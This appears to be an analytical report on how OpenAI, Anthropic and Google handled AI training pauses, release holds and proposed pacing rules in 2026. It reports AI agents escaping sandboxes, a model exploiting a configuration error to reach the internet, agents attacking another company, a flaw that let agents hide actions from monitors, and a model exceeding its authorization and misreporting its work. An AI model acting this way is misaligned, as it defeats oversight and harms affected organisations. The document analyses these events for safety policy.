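| OpenAI: some training, including its biggest run | A few weeks in August | Training restarted by 28 August |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Work restarted on 1 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
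| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still delayed |
| Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | Until its misuse detection improves | Still on hold |

### Two models kept off the market

Anthropic announced Mythos in April but restricted access because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorized group gained access the same day, according to Tech Trenches. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei used this four-month hold to defend the company's strategy.

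Two of the four months passed before the announcement, and Amodei's account is the only public evidence for that period. Some of the time would also have gone into ordinary testing. Extra caution may therefore explain only part of the delay, which was still much longer than any of the training pauses that followed.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. It said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An agent that exceeds its permissions is both unsafe and a poor product, so OpenAI might have withheld the model even if nobody there had worried about a catastrophe.

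The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived nearly two months later. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost at most two months of sales from an upgrade. Outsiders can test GPT-6.2 but can't compare it with GPT-6.1, so they can't tell how serious the original fault was or how far OpenAI corrected it.

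### OpenAI's two pauses in training

OpenAI announced the August pause about a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Altman said the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He also told a newsletter writer that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing should mean taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than waiting a fixed period.

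In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

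Engineers can repair a configuration error and then test the fix, which helps explain how 11 days could be enough. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording leaves open whether a more capable agent could find a harder route.

The public learned only on 23 October that training had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused to match OpenAI could have stayed idle for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had reported several vulnerabilities found in their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities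 that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's delay, release hold and 14-day wait

The best known of the three measures Amodei announced on 30 November is the delay to pretraining. StanislavKrym quotes him as writing that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use all the current models.

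Anthropic is withholding some of its newest frontier models from general release until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Scripps News reports that Amodei called the setbacks in launching models internally and commercially "costly delays". The hold on general release affects sales more directly than the pretraining delay does, because the withheld models already exist.

Outsiders can't tell why a model is not on sale unless the lab explains. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which seemed more powerful than Mythos, and said it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company called this standard research practice, because it trains many exploratory versions that it never means to sell. Staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and producing data. Without Anthropic's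 explanation, the public could easily have assumed the company was withholding Model 2 out of caution.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before new models assist capabilities research will apply to future models. It is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Staff can still use older models for this research during the wait, so Anthropic gives up only the extra help the new model would have provided.

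Even so, the wait goes further than what Anthropic offered in its prospectus. As thezvi reads that document, the company would welcome embedded evaluators on its own but would adopt the rest of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to "close the loop", that is, to use its models to improve their successors. A two-week wait slows that plan only slightly, which is probably why Anthropic was willing to try it alone.

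### What made the labs wait

Of all these decisions, OpenAI's September pause has the best-documented cause, because it followed directly from a model reaching the internet. In August, OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack, the doubts about Astra, and the recent departures of its heads of ethics and safety systems and two other senior people who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. This would fit Wiblin's view that companies listen to worried staff because they fear losing them, but Freedman works outside OpenAI and can't know how its executives weighed the risk of losing staff.

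Fear of lawsuits may also have mattered. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any that suffered a loss might sue. OpenAI and Anthropic were also going through a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. The company's statements and the reporting on the pauses don't establish how much these pressures contributed.

Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused Anthropic's pretraining delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus on 26 October, so the public criticism it faced in November cannot have caused it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, a few days after a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.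 Coxon's resignation and Amodei's own call for slower development both came in September, early enough to have influenced the decision to delay.

Commercial reasons are harder to exclude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus explained the delay as a way to strengthen its defences against the theft of model weights, which are among its most valuable assets. Amodei's essay also gave the quality of alignment as a reason. He wrote that these were "primarily" the reasons, which leaves room for others. For example, a delay could free chips for paying customers when expensive short-term computing was pushing the company into a loss. Anthropic has not said that this played any part.

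The hold on general release fits the employees' warnings that Axios published in November. However, Anthropic's stated condition for ending the hold, better misuse detection, covers only part of what worried them. Better detection would help stop criminals from using a model, but it would not necessarily catch a model that hides its reasoning from its own developers.

OpenAI's engineers knew about the dangers of AI long before July 2026, yet OpenAI paused its frontier training only after its agents had attacked another company. This suggests that the accident prompted the pause, though employees' concern may have influenced how strongly executives responded. The Mythos hold is a better example of foresight, since Anthropic began it months before any of the incidents that became public in July. If Amodei's account is right, the pretraining delay also shows foresight.

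### What the delays cost in sales and progress

Holding Mythos back did not obviously hurt Anthropic's sales. thezvi gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the second quarter, and Mint reported revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of the year. These figures imply revenue of roughly $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, for most of which Anthropic was withholding its best model. Sales might have grown faster with Mythos on the market, but the company could clearly afford to wait.

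Growth slowed only after the hold ended. thezvi links the weaker third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models, data-retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model, and the strength of Astra. The hold could have contributed indirectly, because an earlier release would have given Mythos more time on the market before Astra arrived. No published figures separate that effect from the others.

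Both labs that had held a model back for a few months or stopped training for a few weeks were still near the top in November. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, with 65 points. GPT-6.2 Astra had 62, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon had 61 and 60, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026).

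The six-week pretraining delay could set Anthropic back further than a delay of the same length would have in the past. Amodei points out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. At the pace METR estimates, labs now make about as much progress in six weeks as they once did in twelve. Anthropic should lose less than that, because it can keep running small experiments and improving its existing models through later stages of training. The full effect won't be visible until the next model comes out.

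These modest losses don't prove that caution generally does a lab little harm. The labs chose when to wait and for how long, and they presumably preferred delays they could withstand. A lab would face a much harder choice if a fault took a year to repair. It would have to either release a model it knew was unsafe or wait while its rivals trained several new ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly faced that choice.

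The prospectus's warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic down and reduce its revenue is weak evidence of how much the delay hurt the company. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

The same list includes ways too little caution could cost Anthropic money. People harmed by its models could sue, and the models could develop faster than it can put safeguards in place. Even if its own models did no harm, a serious accident at another lab could lead to public backlash and new regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This last risk resembles the shared loss in the two-lab game.

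### Why the share price is a poor guide

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With the company worth around $1.3 trillion, that was an increase of close to $200 billion. If investors had been rewarding caution, this would strongly support the idea of a race to the top.

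There are at least three reasons to doubt that they were. One is that index funds had to buy shares that day, when MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic. Another is that, as Nolan reports, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown, but investors who believed them could have bought shares because the company's models seemed so powerful.

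The third reason is that investors already knew about the delay. Anthropic had disclosed it five weeks earlier, before the shares began trading, so they had had time to take its cost into account. On 30 November they mostly learned how Amodei explained the delay, what other measures he was taking and what legislation he proposed. The rise therefore doesn't measure the value of six weeks of pretraining, but it does count against the fear that investors would immediately punish a chief executive for talking about slowing down.

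### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches makes the fullest case against taking the delay at face value. Outsiders can't check the dates, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. Anthropic also included the delay among the risks to investors in its prospectus, then presented it after the listing as an example of leadership on safety.

The delay's inclusion in the prospectus also supports Anthropic's case, because a false statement there could expose the company to legal action. For this reason, the article's author concludes that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The prospectus is thus the best public evidence that the delay is real, even though it makes the November announcement less newsworthy. It does not confirm that the training would otherwise have begun in November or that Anthropic will use the time well.

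The complaint that products kept shipping is accurate. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The pretraining delay did not reduce the danger from models already in use, but it was never meant to, and income from current models allows a company to postpone the next one. The hold on general release is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because it keeps some finished models from paying customers.

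Tech Trenches also finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings so often come near a product launch or financing event, though the author admits having no proof that anyone timed them. But labs now launch products so often that almost any announcement will fall near a launch. The publicity also doesn't match the size of the sacrifices. The six-week delay got a long essay and worldwide news coverage, while the much longer Mythos hold got a defensive post on X months afterwards. A company that withheld models mainly to impress people would probably have publicized the longer hold more.

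The criticism of the 14-day wait is stronger. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research, though some work is both. Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes he does not say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the model. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

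### What rivals did in the meantime

When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards described there. In the report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. One analyst told Axios that if Anthropic alone refused to pause, it would most likely reach AGI first. Three months later, the two companies' best models were only three points apart on the Artificial Analysis index.

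Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause. It probably didn't plan the launch to take advantage of the pause, since labs prepare releases well in advance and the press had not yet reported the pause. Anthropic's timing was more suggestive earlier that month, when it cut medical and biological interventions in the same week that OpenAI warned about Astra's safeguards. Anthropic gained a selling point from OpenAI's caution, whether or not it meant to, though its customers' complaints were reason enough for the change.

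Google made none of these delays and released models quickly throughout the autumn. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon around the day OpenAI restarted training, then released Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Google released these four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Together, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released seven new models in the ten days from 9 to 18 November.

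Google also competed on price by temporarily offering Carbon, its strongest model, for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). OpenAI charged four times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra. Neon soon won over some demanding users. One wrote that Neon had solved problems that no other model, including Fable 5.2, could solve, although thezvi notes that Google employees were amplifying much of the praise.

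This does not establish that Google was exploiting its rivals' caution. Google said Neon had the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, so there is no sign that it loosened its safeguards to release the model sooner. Preparing a new model takes months, so Google must have started work on these models before it could have known about OpenAI's September pause or Anthropic's pretraining delay. An internal decision to bring a launch forward because a rival had stopped would be better evidence that it was exploiting their caution, but no such decision has become public.

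There is also no sign that rivals eased off, as Gan's model predicts they would when one lab slows down. Releases can't show whether they did either, because Gan's prediction is about how much computing labs devote to research, which they keep secret. Customers could not have left Anthropic in November over a model that had not begun pretraining. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will probably lose them in 2027, when its rivals may be selling models they trained while Anthropic was waiting.

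## Common limits and laws that would remove the penalty for caution

During its September pause, OpenAI could not tell whether its rivals were being equally careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman complain that the company increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Many employees had already concluded that one lab's restraint is not enough. Axios reported that Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, compared an AI "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said the labs had to coordinate to slow it down.

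### What a common rule has to do

To remove the penalty for caution, a rule has to set a limit, give someone a way to detect breaches, and ensure that a lab loses more than it gains by breaking the limit. A promise to be careful sets no limit, so nobody can say when a lab has broken it.

The fine needed to deter a breach depends on how often inspectors catch one. If a lab would gain $2 billion by ignoring the limit and inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to be more than $4 billion. If they catch one in ten, it has to be more than $20 billion.

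In the two-lab game, a penalty, like a customer's premium, has to be much larger to end a race than to prevent one. When the loss from a disaster is 100, a lab gains 4.5 by going Fast against a Careful rival, so an expected penalty of 5 is enough to keep both labs Careful. Against a Fast rival, a lab gains 18 by going Fast too, so only an expected penalty above 18 would persuade it to slow down. A regulator who can block a model needs smaller fines, because blocking the model takes away most of the gain. But the regulator has to learn of the breach in time, which is difficult when labs can hide their capabilities.

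The main proposals of late 2026 meet these requirements unevenly:

| Proposal | Limit on development | How others would detect a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Capability levels, measured partly by how well a model predicts text; no figure yet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amodei's five principles | A 60–90 day wait before a new model helps build its successors, and capability thresholds set by an agency | Mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | The government could block training, internal use or release |
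| White House Accord | None | Internal controls and outside audits | No penalty |

### Thresholds based on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of these values is the log-perplexity, and raising e to that power gives the perplexity. For example, if a model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

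In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

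Pachocki wants labs to agree on how to test such models before anyone first uses them. He also proposes common limits that no lab would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This would tie the pace of development to progress in safety, but he does not say where the first limit should be.

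Perplexity has the advantage of giving one number that researchers have tracked for years, whether people or AI systems did the research behind a model. Someone at METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

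Comparing labs is harder. Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, according to Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the log-perplexity per token is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Measuring per character would remove this difference. The labs would also need a common set of test texts, since OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders can't see.

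A lab could also manipulate its perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could read the training code and data.

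Two problems remain even if nobody cheats. Pachocki admits that perplexity doesn't measure gains made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, and Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Labs could also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, so capabilities could jump if the limit rose or one lab broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and the labs could improve it later.

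Altman and Brockman's essay of 30 November builds on Pachocki's idea. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal lacks the details that would make it enforceable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it relies on agreement between companies and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the limit.

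### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants Congress to make the rules instead. His principles would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block ones that posed an unacceptable risk.
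- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A new model with much greater capabilities could not help develop later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators could block models that passed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the most concrete limit in either plan, but it delays progress by less than its length. Suppose a lab needs 180 more days to build its next model with the AI it already has, and a newly trained model would make the work 1.5 times as fast. If the lab can use the new model immediately, it finishes in 120 days. If it has to wait 75 days, it does 75 days' work with the old AI and the remaining 105 days' work in 70 days with the new one, so it finishes in 145 days, only 25 days later. If the new model tripled the speed, the same wait would delay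 the lab by 50 days, so the rule has the most effect when AI is accelerating research the most.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of the 60–90 day wait with a model built by the AI Futures Project. If the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. By the same model's estimate, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

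The threshold principle could slow the labs more, but only if an agency can judge whether safety has improved enough. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no specific values. Lifland would rather limit the computing power labs may use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than the quality of a safety argument, but they would still have to decide which work counts as research. More efficient methods would also gradually weaken the limit.

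In June, Anthropic proposed fines that would be tied to a company's global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). A fine set as a percentage of revenue deters a large lab better than a fixed sum, because it grows with the company. These fines and the power to block a model would make Amodei's plan much closer to an enforceable rule than OpenAI's.

### Embedded evaluators

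Waiting periods and thresholds work only if someone can see what happens inside a lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the danger behind the Hugging Face attack, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Such a test also reveals little about whether the lab monitors all its internal uses of the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack did happen during internal testing.

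Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports but can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators with less access work under stricter terms, and the biosecurity group SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

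The reports published so far mostly come from work that began before this arrangement. They include METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and an account of the vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's internal systems. The public could not have learned this information by using a released model. But the OpenAI findings came out months after the review, and a regulator enforcing a 60-day wait would need information much sooner.

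Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so six evaluators amount to one for almost 900 staff. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell notes that those inspectors work in larger teams and follow methods developed over decades. A regulator with legal powers also backs the bank inspectors, whereas METR can publish a finding but cannot delay a model.

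### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast the companies develop AI, so in his model the race still takes 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule.

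This result follows directly from the model's assumption that labs choose their speed only by weighing income, the prize and the danger. A real audit could still slow a lab if a bad report frightened its customers, staff or insurers, so his estimate is best read as the effect of audits that nobody acts on.

The comparison between 18 and 69 months depends on stronger assumptions. Gan assumes that the labs are identical, that each spends a constant share of its computing on research, that customers' losses from waiting don't count, and that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing on research. No level of competition can explain that share if the race takes less than about 13 months or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, so someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent can't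 use the comparison.

Lifland's estimates don't provide independent support for Gan's, because Gan took several of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan's more general point doesn't depend on the numbers. He argues that an audit makes a lab more careful only if a bad result has consequences for the lab, and that the accord leaves those consequences to public opinion.

### When antitrust law gets in the way

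Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle to an agreement to slow down than to most other cooperation between labs. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Labs can usually tell each other about a security flaw or agree on how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, because each lab still decides what to build and when to sell it. If three labs agreed to train nothing stronger for six months, their customers would have to wait for better products. Courts are very suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they supply.

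A safety motive might not protect such an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to limit the pace of AI development because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. A court might treat a limit on one dangerous kind of model more leniently than a general ban on price competition, but executives who agreed to such a limit would be taking a legal risk.

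Labs do not need an exemption to slow down independently, publish their perplexity figures or lobby together for a law. They also do not need one to obey a law, because companies that follow the same statute are not making an agreement with one another. Amodei's plan therefore largely avoids the need for an exemption, but OpenAI's would need one if the shared thresholds delayed products.

Existing American laws offer possible models for an antitrust exemption that would let labs agree on a limit among themselves. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though that would not prevent private lawsuits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats registered research and standard-setting projects more leniently, but an agreement to withhold products might fall outside it. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies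 a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. A similar exemption could let labs discuss a limit under supervision but leave them liable if they also discussed prices. It would not protect them from European competition law.

### Duties that already apply

Frontier labs already have some legal duties. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, report on new frontier models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's comparable law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The June framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal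 Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the EU rules cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

None of these laws limits how fast labs can develop AI, and their penalties differ greatly. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue, or about 11 days' worth. A fine of that size might deter a lab from hiding an incident, but not from breaking a rule if doing so would give it a lasting lead.

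### Who would write and enforce the rules

Some critics suspect that the leading labs want regulation because it would protect them from rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei answers that small companies would be exempt. This exemption would protect a company like Argil but do less for a new lab that hopes to reach the frontier, since the lab would face the full costs of regulation just as it became a serious rival.

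A fixed ceiling on capability would let weaker labs catch up while the leaders waited below it. A rule that let each lab use a certain share of its computing power for research would favour the labs that already owned the most chips. Legislators who don't want to protect the leaders therefore have a reason to prefer the ceiling, even though computing use is easier to measure than capability.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei tries to prevent abuse by asking for "a well-defined administrative process" before the government blocks a model. Such a process would protect a lab from an official's arbitrary decision, but it could also give the lab months to fight an urgent order. Lifland thinks regulators will have to make disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is too immature, but he would still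 rather give them the power to block models than trust companies to judge their own risks.

Critics raised the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft federal bill, objecting that it made an order to stop a model too hard to obtain and that it overrode state laws. If regulators must prove that a model would cause a catastrophe before they can stop it, they face the same burden as the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. Overriding state laws would also remove a second authority that might act when federal regulators did not.

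Anthropic had already said in its June framework that any override should be "surgical". In November, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and for a government power to block both training and release. These principles answer much of the criticism of the draft, but they are only an outline. The final wording of a bill would determine how quickly a regulator could act and what it would have to prove. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

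### China and the size of the slowdown

An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei estimates that American labs lead Chinese models by at most six to twelve months in most cases, and he wants to protect that lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on remote access to data centres. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China throughout the year.

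Competition with China is a weak argument against Amodei's 60–90 day waiting period, which would use up two to five months of the United States' lead if Lifland's estimates are right. It is a strong argument against a very long slowdown by the United States alone. The common rule in Gan's model adds 51 months, and even a twelve-month lead would cover less than a quarter of that.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same limit. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. This plan allows for the possibility that China won't comply, but the early months of the pause would use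 up part of the lead the United States would need if the talks failed.

OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki have also proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. An agreement between governments would need the same limit, inspections and consequences as one between labs, and its inspectors would need access to data centres in both countries. The incident hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September lets each side report an accident but not check the other's training.

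Others consider any pacing too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would avoid arguments about what pace is safe, but an agency would still have to decide which models it covered and detect anyone training one.

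### What employees could add

Employees could greatly help to detect breaches. An engineer may know that a team used a new model during its waiting period, or that managers relabelled capabilities research as safety work. Six evaluators could easily miss this unless someone told them where to look. Suppose evaluators find 30 per cent of breaches by themselves and employees report half of the rest. The share detected then rises to 65 per cent, and the fine needed to deter a breach falls from more than three times the lab's gain to about one and a half times.

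Staff need to know they may talk to the evaluators. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Korbak, by contrast, says OpenAI fired him for how he communicated with METR. A law on embedded evaluators could protect staff who bring warnings to them, which California's whistleblower law does not clearly do.

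Employees would be most useful in enforcing limits whose violation they can recognize. An engineer can usually tell whether a model worked on its successor in its first 60 days, but may not know whether safeguards have improved enough to justify crossing a capability threshold, and colleagues could honestly disagree.
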